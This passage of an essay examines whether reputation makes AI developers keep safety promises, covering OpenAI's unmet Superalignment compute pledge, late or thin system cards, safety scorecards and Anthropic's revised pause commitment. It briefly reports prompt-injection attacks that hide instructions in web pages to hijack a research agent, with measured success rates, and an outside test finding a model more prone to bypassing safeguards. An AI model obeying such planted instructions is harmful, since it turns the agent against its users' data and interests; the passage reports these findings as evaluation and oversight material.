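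**Buyers can find out.** A customer can see that a system card is missing but cannot see that the developer skipped a test or rushed it. Customers can also learn of lapses from others, however. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all the reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the frauds, while investors, auditors and the main financial regulator could not be relied on to do so. If AI lapses come to light in the same way, one safety researcher who talks to a reporter may do more to expose them than a large number of users.

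Dyck and colleagues also found that people were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or stood to earn a reward. Employees of AI developers have the information but may lose a lot of money by speaking up. The study could include only frauds that somebody eventually reported, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed hidden. False accounts usually lead to a cash shortage eventually, but a skipped safety test may have no visible effect, especially if the model turns out to be harmless.

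**Buyers can switch.** Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a customer who leaves one over a weakened pause pledge may find that its rivals have weakened theirs too. The customer must then accept the same fault from another seller or settle for a less capable model. But many businesses already use models from several developers and can move some of their work without cancelling anything.

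Partial switching is easy to overlook, but researchers have measured it in other industries. CFA Institute's *Corporate Fraud and the Value of Reputations in the Product Market* (2014) summarises a comparison of 168 companies that committed fraud with 168 similar ones. The comparison tracked whether a large customer ended the relationship after the fraud came out, and whether the company's sales became less dependent on that customer. The second measure would detect a buyer that quietly moved half its orders elsewhere. The summary also notes that fraud was costly for the large customers, so leaving may be costly even for a buyer with good reason to do so.

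A brand bond puts at stake only the premium that customers pay because they trust the developer on safety. Even a developer that is losing money may expect large profits later, but much of that profit might have nothing to do with trust. If customers pay extra because a model writes better code, they will keep paying after a safety lapse as long as the code is still better.

That part could still be large in absolute terms. If Jovanovic's 8.3 percent applied to a developer worth $500 billion, its reputation would be worth about $41.5 billion, far more than a few weeks of testing is likely to cost. But the estimate concerns defects in products that people bought. Applying it to a promise about catastrophic risk assumes the first premise, that customers care about the promise.

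**The developer values the future enough.** Some people in AI expect a decisive race, in which the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system gains a lead that nobody can overcome. Suppose winning is worth 1,000 to a developer, and skipping a month of promised tests would raise its chance of winning from 30 to 35 percent. Skipping them is then worth 50, so a reputational bond of 30 is too small to prevent it. The developer will also discount the bond, because its reputation matters only if there is still competition afterwards. If it thinks there is an even chance that this release will settle the race, it will value the bond at 15.

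This version of the last-period problem arises even if nobody knows the final date, as long as the developer believes the end might be near and speed could decide who wins. Competition normally strengthens a reputational bond by giving unhappy customers somewhere to go. In a race, it also raises the gain from breaking a promise. A developer might even break its promise for what it sees as a good reason, if it believes a less careful rival would otherwise win.

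The usual reply is that developers don't know which release will be decisive, and most releases so far have been followed by a rival's. A developer that treats every launch as the last will soon damage its reputation while it still has a business to run. It also has to attract investors and staff before the supposedly decisive release, and some of them may care about its record. Managers who believe the race will be decisive also have reason to be cautious, because an uncontrolled system could harm them too. That motive may be powerful, but it doesn't depend on customers and would be just as strong at a company with no brand.

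### When one developer's lapse costs the whole industry

So far, the developer that breaks a promise has borne the loss. The Soviet factories without brand names bore only part of the loss from their own bad products. Klein and Leffler explain in their third footnote that when buyers can't identify which firm made a product, the firms share a collective reputation, and a bad product from one firm reduces every firm's future sales.

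With five developers of equal size, a lapse that costs the industry 100 in future profit costs the offender 20. If the offender saves 30 from the lapse, it gains 10 overall, while its four rivals lose 80 between them. All five would be better off if they could bind one another to avoid such lapses, but each would prefer to be exempt.

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) develops the idea for groups whose members' individual records are only partly visible. Outsiders judge each member partly by the group's behaviour. If they expect the worst, members gain little from honesty and have less reason to practise it, so the group's bad name can persist. Newcomers may suffer for the conduct of people who left long ago. In AI, a careful developer would gain little from its care if the public had already decided that no AI company keeps its word.

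Customers know whose model they are using, so Klein and Leffler's condition doesn't hold for them. It more plausibly holds for voters and legislators, who may hear that "AI companies" broke their promises and support rules for all of them. Evidence on whether product recalls hurt rivals is mixed. Jarrell and Peltzman found that a recall lowered competitors' share prices too, but *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, which used a larger sample, found that competitors gained in the short term. The second result suggests that buyers, or at least investors, can tell companies apart when the news names one of them.

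Collective reputation also makes the damage from a lapse harder to measure. If the lapse hurts every developer equally, comparing the offender with its rivals will show no effect, however large the damage.

### What the theory predicts for each kind of lapse

The theory's predictions depend on whom a promise protected and what the developer did to it. The predictions in the table are for cases where customers learn of the lapse and can switch to another developer.

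| Lapse | If the promise protected customers | If it protected only outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The largest loss, affecting trust in the developer's other promises | No loss of sales without a disaster, a lawsuit or a new law |
| Late | A small loss, unless customers needed the protection in the meantime | No loss |
| Narrowed | Loss of the customers who relied on the part that was dropped | No loss |
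| Withdrawn | Loss of whatever customers paid extra for the promise | No loss, and perhaps a gain if the product improves or arrives sooner |

A developer should lose more if it is caught secretly missing a promise than if it openly withdraws one. An open withdrawal lets customers pay less or leave before their next purchase, so the developer loses the premium attached to the promise but hasn't deceived anyone about what they are buying. But withdrawals are much easier to detect, so a developer may still expect to lose less by missing a promise quietly. Publishing a system card protects outsiders as well as customers, but the theory predicts that a developer that breaks a promise to publish one will lose only as much as the card is worth to buyers.

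If a developer drops a pause pledge and keeps all its customers, that is consistent with Klein and Leffler's theory, under which those customers had no reason to leave, but it is evidence against relying on the bond to protect the public. It would be a problem for the theory if a developer broke a promise about its customers' own data and lost no business, provided that the customers had relied on the promise and had somewhere else to go. A clear loss of customers after a lapse that endangered only strangers would also be a problem, because it would mean that buyers care more about third parties than the theory assumes.

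If reputation is collective, bad news about one developer should also hurt its rivals. If developers expect a decisive race, they are likely to break more promises, including ones their customers value, when a rival is about to release a model.

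## OpenAI's unfulfilled compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend part of its computing power on working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the post containing the promise, announced a new research team to be led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI said that over the following four years it would devote 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, which developers need both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers.

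Leike explained the number in two podcast interviews soon afterwards. In episode 24 of a podcast on AI risk, Filan (2023) asked why OpenAI had not chosen 5 or 80 percent. Leike answered that the share had to be large enough to show the company was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could keep training leading models. "Secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI could already use or had ordered.

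The team needed a lot of compute because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and then to run that system on a huge scale. Leike told Filan that with the pledge, the team could be confident that "there will be compute to do this". He added that the researchers didn't yet know how to use it well and might need much less.

### Refused requests and resignations

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the Superalignment team never came close to getting a fifth. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and the sources said others, including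 the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said its more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work after it failed, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments about chips. But another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

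That disagreement affects how to judge the promise. If the shortage began with the boardroom fight, OpenAI may have made a sincere promise that became too costly to keep, like the firm in Klein's difficult year. If the shortage began immediately, it's harder to believe the company ever planned to deliver.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. Sutskever left on friendly terms, at least in public. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quoted his hope for a future AI that would be "both safe and beneficial". Leike was much more critical, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time. CNN (2024) quoted his complaint that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Compute was therefore one of several grievances for Leike, and Sutskever had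 an obvious reason to leave that was unrelated to it.

OpenAI then disbanded the team less than a year into the four-year period and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. But Leike made the central complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to OODA Loop, a member of the team also told the news site TechCrunch that managers often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. This person may have been one of Kahn's sources. The evidence is strong that the team did not get a fifth, but whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it had promised.

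### What the words required

Five US senators asked Altman in a letter of 22 July 2024 whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually devoting.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was still upholding the promise, NDTV reported. In his letter, he described it as a promise to dedicate at least 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period", and said it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". In his answer on the pledge, he gave no figure for the compute used so far.

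Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for a single team. In the original post, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. In a 2023 interview for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, long before the dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team".

But Kwon also described the pledge too broadly. OpenAI had pledged the compute for aligning superintelligence, and had written that the new team's work came on top of its existing efforts to make current models safer and to reduce misuse and bias. Those existing efforts are also AI safety work, so under Kwon's description they could count towards the 20 percent. The original text supports a reading between the two positions, in which any team could use the compute, but only to work on aligning superintelligence.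 In the terms used for other lapses, OpenAI narrowed its commitment while maintaining that it had kept it.

The Superalignment researchers still had good reason to expect a large part of the compute. The post's opening paragraph introduced the team and the 20 percent as a single effort, and OpenAI had set up no other group for the purpose.

The timing is much less clear. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first with most of the compute in the final year. The wording best fits a total due by July 2027, because OpenAI set no minimum for any single year. On that reading, OpenAI could still meet the pledge because the deadline has not passed. Starting slowly would have been reasonable while the researchers had nothing useful to run, but it is harder to justify when they were asking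 for chips and managers were refusing.

OpenAI made clear that the 20 percent applied only to compute it had secured by July 2023, not to anything it ordered afterwards, but many people later forgot this. Filan asked whether the share would stay the same as OpenAI bought more, and Leike said only that it would depend on how things went. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources in general, and NDTV described Kwon's reply the same way. Kwon's letter included the words "we had secured", but a reader who didn't already know about the limit could easily have missed it.

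### The readings in numbers

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, all running from the first day, and its total then doubled every year, reaching 800,000 in the fourth year. These numbers are invented to show how much the readings of the pledge differ. The table gives the number of chips OpenAI would have had to keep working on the problem under each reading.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all chips in year 4 |
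|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips, every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 chips, every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then the rest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 2.1% |
| 20% of all chips, including later purchases | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 20% |

The last row shows the promise many people thought they heard. Over four years, it requires 15 times as much compute as either of the two rows above it. Even among the readings the text allows, the first-year requirement ranges from 1,000 to 20,000 chips, so someone who knew that the researchers had 1,500 chips could not have said whether OpenAI was badly behind schedule or slightly ahead of it.

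The table also shows that a pledge based on a fixed stock of compute quickly becomes small relative to a growing company's total. Even on the strictest reading of the text, the four-year total of 80,000 chip-years is only a tenth of the compute available in the fourth year. OpenAI's actual growth has been very large. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Quartz (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren put its long-term spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years. The pledge would have been most burdensome at the start, when a fifth of the 2023 stock was still a large part of OpenAI's compute. By 2026 the company could probably have made up the shortfall without much effect on its products.

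### The 1 to 2 percent figure and the 2026 evidence

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an estimate that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew, which summarised the investigation, did not specify whether this was a percentage of the compute secured by July 2023 or of a later, larger total. If it was the former, the team in the example would have had 1,000 to 2,000 chips, well short of even the 5 percent reading. That would fit the pledge only if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute near the end of the pledge period, and it closed the team long before then.

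The figure covers one team, so OpenAI could reply that other groups were doing the rest of the work. Kwon's letter is consistent with that reply but provides no numbers. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning threats to humanity's survival, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." This remark is weak evidence about a research budget, but a company devoting a large part of its 2023 compute to superintelligence should have been able to offer a researcher for an interview.

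Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had funded in its early years, did not settle whether the company kept its compute pledge. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the case as a fight over whether either Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. But Musk's central claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to steal a charity. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

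In August 2026, another 20 percent figure appeared that is easy to confuse with the pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI had begun closer monitoring of its riskiest work, which increased the compute used for that work by about a fifth. This is a real expense, which OpenAI said it would not pass on to customers. But the percentage applies only to certain projects, and OpenAI introduced the monitoring to deal with dangers from models it was already building. The monitoring could count towards the pledge as Kwon described it, but under the original wording it would count only as far as it helped to align superintelligence.

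### Who could have enforced the pledge

In the Klein–Leffler model, every buyer learns of cheating before the next purchase, but nobody outside OpenAI could see how it allocated its chips. The public found out because insiders resigned or talked to reporters. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

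OpenAI had set no rule for measuring compliance, so better access alone would not have solved the problem. A promise that outsiders could check would have specified an amount of chip time, a minimum for each year and the kinds of research that qualified, and would have let someone independent inspect the usage records. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the company was giving four outside organisations, including METR, an internal role assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Assessors with similar access to computing records could audit a compute pledge.

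OpenAI also did not put down a deposit when it made the promise, since it only announced how it would use compute it already had or had ordered. It could use any chips it withheld from the safety researchers to train or run a product.

Customers had little reason to object. A business paying for ChatGPT in 2024 lost nothing it could notice when the research got less compute than promised, and it may even have gained if the chips went into a better product. Neither Kahn nor the senators pointed to a customer who had paid more because of the pledge or asked for it in a contract. Without such customers, OpenAI had no brand capital at stake in the pledge. This was foreseeable in 2023, since anyone could see from OpenAI's post that the promise was not about the product.

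Customers might still have taken the pledge as a sign of the company's character. Leike encouraged that inference when he told Wiblin that the pledge showed OpenAI was "really serious about this problem" and that nobody had forced the company to make it. Kahn later wrote that the lapse raised doubts about whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments.

Researchers relied on the pledge most. OpenAI's announcement was partly a job advertisement, and the promise of compute helped to recruit people who could have worked elsewhere. They learned of the lapse directly, because managers were refusing their requests for compute. They could respond by leaving, and some did. That year, the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of human-level AI fell from about 30 to 16, according to former employee Daniel Kokotajlo (Fortune, 2024).

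These researchers are the closest match to the cheated buyers in Klein and Leffler's model, but they had less power. The model's buyers can switch sellers without losing anything, while researchers who left and spoke out believed they could lose valuable shares. Threatening to leave also works only if the employer wants its staff to stay and do the same work, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days of the team's leaders leaving.

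## Late, thin and missing safety documentation

Outsiders can check a promise to publish safety documents without help from an insider, because anyone can see whether a new model has a system card. Few safety commitments can be checked this way. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could see how the company allocated its chips. How much else outsiders can check depends on what the developer puts in the card.

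OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is detailed. Deep Research is a ChatGPT tool that spends tens of minutes searching the web and then writes a report. An attacker could hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page, so OpenAI measured how often such attacks worked. In tests that included images, one type of attack succeeded 18.5 percent of the time before OpenAI added its safeguards and 2.6 percent afterwards. A business with confidential files would want those figures before buying. OpenAI also reported that the tool rated "medium" in all four categories of its Preparedness Framework, and that it was the first model to rate that high for cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated medium or lower, so readers could confirm that the release was within the rules and that the tool was at the limit.

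A detailed card also gives critics material for complaints. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher bases a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, on an admission on page 29 of OpenAI's safety report. A developer that cared only about its reputation might prefer a few weeks of complaints about a missing card to a permanent record of what its tests found.

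A card is the closest buyers can get to inspecting a model before they pay, so one published after the release comes too late for the first buyers. A three-week delay costs a monthly subscriber at most one payment, but a business that has rebuilt its software around the model has more to lose by leaving. The public faces a different risk, because people can misuse a model from the day it is released. A late card also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the developer finished its tests before the release.

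### Five releases without a card

| Model | Release | Safety document | Delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | More testing before wider release |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" version |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | – | Not a frontier model |
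| Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 7 days | Tests of an earlier model applied |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | – | For earlier Pro versions: same underlying model |

OpenAI launched Deep Research for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan (*Introducing deep research*, 2025) without publishing a system card. It released the card on the day it opened the tool to its $20 Plus subscribers, according to Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025). *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, called the omission "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. It also quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, who regretted that the company had published neither a card nor even a brief account of its red-teaming. An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research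 System Card*, asked the company not to wait for the Plus launch.

In the card, OpenAI said it had tested the tool rigorously before the first launch and had then run more tests before giving more people access. Releasing a risky product to a small group first is sensible, though a price of $200 a month wouldn't deter a serious attacker. But if the main tests were complete by 2 February, OpenAI could have published those results then and added the rest later.

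Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free from the day Google released it. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes it as arguably the most capable model any company had released. Google advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks, but Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* noted that the announcement did not include the word "safety". On 2 April 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different reason for the missing model card, saying that the company considered the release experimental.

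The card that followed was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). It lacked important results, such as details of attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. Bankston thought that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or was holding back the results until the final version was released to everyone. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

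Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out a policy that fits Bankston's second explanation. Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. It published further technical reports by June. On 28 April, Google added a mention of outside testers to the card, but according to PauseAI it never named them or disclosed whether any government had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that British MPs later protested.

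Kahn and Nolan found that Meta's model card for Llama 4, released the same month, was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 and told reporters it did not plan to. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a published safety evaluation. CyberScoop reported that an outside firm, SplxAI, then tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells AI red-teaming, so it has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but buyers would expect a safety report to include this kind of result.

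In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced this and other records, and *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explained how Google had measured them, but Google published no safety results at launch.

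The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run extra safety tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and it became clear that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. Google's website now lists the 84.6 percent score under the name *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*.

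The results, when they came, were mostly reassuring. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that, in a full evaluation focused on Deep Think mode, the model reached none of the capability levels the company's framework treats as critical. But in one AI research task, the model cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while a human expert's solution took 94. It also solved nearly every run of three tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) that no earlier model had solved consistently. For a week, people outside Google could use the model without access to these results. The model card is also thin, as *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* complained. It summarizes the dangerous-capability tests briefly and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the training data, known limitations and mitigations.

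OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro three weeks after the Deep Think update. It published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the cheaper version released the same day, but the card did not cover Pro. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means "state of the art"), Parv Mahajan and a co-author pointed out the gap. They noticed it by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the previous Pro version instead of the Thinking version and getting much better results than they expected.

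They then corrected their post after readers pointed out that OpenAI's Pro versions had lacked separate cards since o3-pro in 2025, and that "Pro" is probably not a different model. It seems to run the ordinary model several times in parallel and pick the best answer. After the correction, they still wanted separate tests, though they thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk.

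Developers have also improved their documentation. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report in April 2025, the same week it defended not publishing one for GPT-4.1. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with a card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), that by its own account contained more essential information than earlier ones. It also published a separate report on the dangerous-capability tests, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google had already given an earlier version of Deep Think its own card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which makes it harder to argue that a reasoning mode doesn't need one.

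### What the promises allowed

The White House commitments contain no exception for experimental models. The companies promised reports "for all new significant model public releases", and Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public. Google also claimed that the model led common benchmarks, so the commitments covered it whether "frontier" meant the best models of 2023 or of 2025.

Google's better defence is that the companies promised to publish reports without saying when. A card published 22 days after the model's release therefore doesn't clearly break the promise, and customers can't punish a developer for missing a deadline it never set. Anthropic's promise to release a card *with* every model is stricter because it fixes the date.

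The thinness of Google's first card is harder to defend than its lateness. Under the White House text, developers should publish the results of adversarial testing, but may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The Seoul text also lets them withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, although they should share it with their home government. These exceptions would cover the details of a successful attack, but not obviously a summary of how often attacks succeeded, which OpenAI had published for Deep Research.

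In Seoul, the companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, and the wording of the promise supports the charge, since Google could have answered that no outsiders took part. PauseAI's other charge, that Google broke the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment, is weaker because that promise was to run tests, and Google said it had run them.

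OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 fits the wording of the White House commitment better than Google's defence of Gemini. The original scope was ambiguous about whether the frontier moves as models improve. Wang and colleagues point out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's best model, so the company owed no report under the revised wording. This is a weakness in the promise, because a customer choosing GPT-4.1 needed to know about that model's safeguards, however it compared with o3.

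Developers often have good reason to carry over evaluations from an earlier model, because repeating every test after each small update would take time and money and teach them very little. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quotes a good example of this from OpenAI's card for GPT-5. OpenAI explained that results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version, so it did not repeat most of the tests. But it did test Pro's biology abilities separately, because the ordinary version was already close to the "High" threshold and the extra computing could push Pro further. OpenAI gave outsiders no such explanation for GPT-5.4 Pro, and they couldn't tell whether it had repeated the biology tests.

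Google first defended the Deep Think update by citing tests that covered a different model. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, it later said that the framework did not strictly require new tests but that it had run some anyway. The framework calls for an evaluation when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and it's hard to see how a rise from 31.1 to 84.6 percent on a benchmark of abstract puzzles would not qualify. That benchmark doesn't measure danger, but the framework's condition is about performance. If Google ran the tests before the launch, though, it did what the framework required and was only late in publishing the results.

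### What the scorecards measure

These cases became known because critics complained about them, so they can't show how often developers publish good documents on time. Two larger studies compare companies more systematically.

In a paper at the 2025 AIES conference on AI ethics, Wang and colleagues scored the signatories of the White House commitments on 30 indicators taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. For each company and indicator, they searched the company's own publications, using an AI search tool to find extra documents, which they then read themselves. They ignored leaks and press reports. The average score was a little over half, but the weakest category, the security of model weights, averaged only 17 percent (8 of a possible 48 points). That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the signatories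 largely don't develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The study scores what companies disclose, not what they do, so a company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignored. The scores are most meaningful for public reporting, which has seven of the 30 indicators, because failing to disclose there comes close to breaking a promise. But no indicator measures whether a report came out on time, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, before all five releases in the table. OpenAI's top score therefore doesn't reflect Deep Research or GPT-4.1.

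The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for summer 2026 is more recent and much broader. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside graders, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average of the area grades, on the American scale where an A is 4.0.

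| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

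The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The C appears to be correct, because a C+ starts at 2.3. After the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

On risk assessment, the reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because its system cards are less detailed. They found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people do harm. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. Even a card published on release day may therefore come after the first period of risk.

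The information-sharing grades are a poor guide to whether a developer publishes its cards promptly, because none of the ten indicators in that area measures promptness. The indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Google DeepMind could therefore get a B− a few months after the Deep Think episode without the grade being a judgment of that episode.

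The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report and often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights and leave safety controls to the businesses using them. The four lowest-ranked companies, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, did not answer the survey. Their low ranks may reflect how little they disclosed as well as worse safety practices.

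## Promises withdrawn or reinterpreted

A developer can get out of an inconvenient promise without breaking it, either by announcing a new promise in its place or by keeping the old wording and arguing that it doesn't cover the case.

A company breaches a promise when it breaks terms that are still in force, and revises one when it changes the terms first and then follows the new ones. Anthropic breached its own policy when it finished a round of tests three days late, and revised the policy when it replaced the whole document in February 2026. Both count as lapses, but people disagree about whether a company should lose its reputation for revising a promise openly.

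### What an open revision should cost

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that openly revises a promise cheats nobody, but it loses the premium that customers paid for the promise. A firm would therefore announce a revision only once keeping the promise cost more than the premium was worth.

There is also a practical case for leniency toward open revisions. Suppose a company loses brand capital worth 30 whenever customers notice a lapse. They are certain to notice an open revision but may have only a one in ten chance of discovering a secret breach, so the company expects to lose 30 from the first and 3 from the second. Customers who want companies to be candid about changed plans therefore have to punish open revisions less than the secret breaches they discover.

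This reasoning suits a promise that is useful every year. A promise to pause is more like insurance, since it barely restricts the developer until a model becomes dangerous, and then it may restrict it severely. An insurer might charge 5 a year to cover a flood that comes once in twenty years and does 100 of damage. If it can cancel every policy when the river starts to rise, it will collect the premiums and never pay a claim. The cover is worthless from the start, even though the insurer gives notice and follows its terms. Likewise, a promise to pause is not a commitment if the developer can withdraw it as soon as it requires a pause.

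So a lot depends on when and why the company revises its promises. Dropping a test that turned out to measure nothing leaves people as safe as before, but a company that drops a safeguard because it became expensive just when a model required it is behaving like the insurer. Companies usually have reasons of both kinds, and outsiders see only the reasons that companies publish.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

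In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The May 2025 version still committed Anthropic, regardless of what its rivals did, to keeping risks "below acceptable levels" before training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm.

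Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could dramatically speed up research, for example, the policy recommends that every developer be able to argue convincingly that even the most powerful states could not steal or misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and public reports. It aspires to the industry-wide standard but "cannot commit" to meeting it alone.

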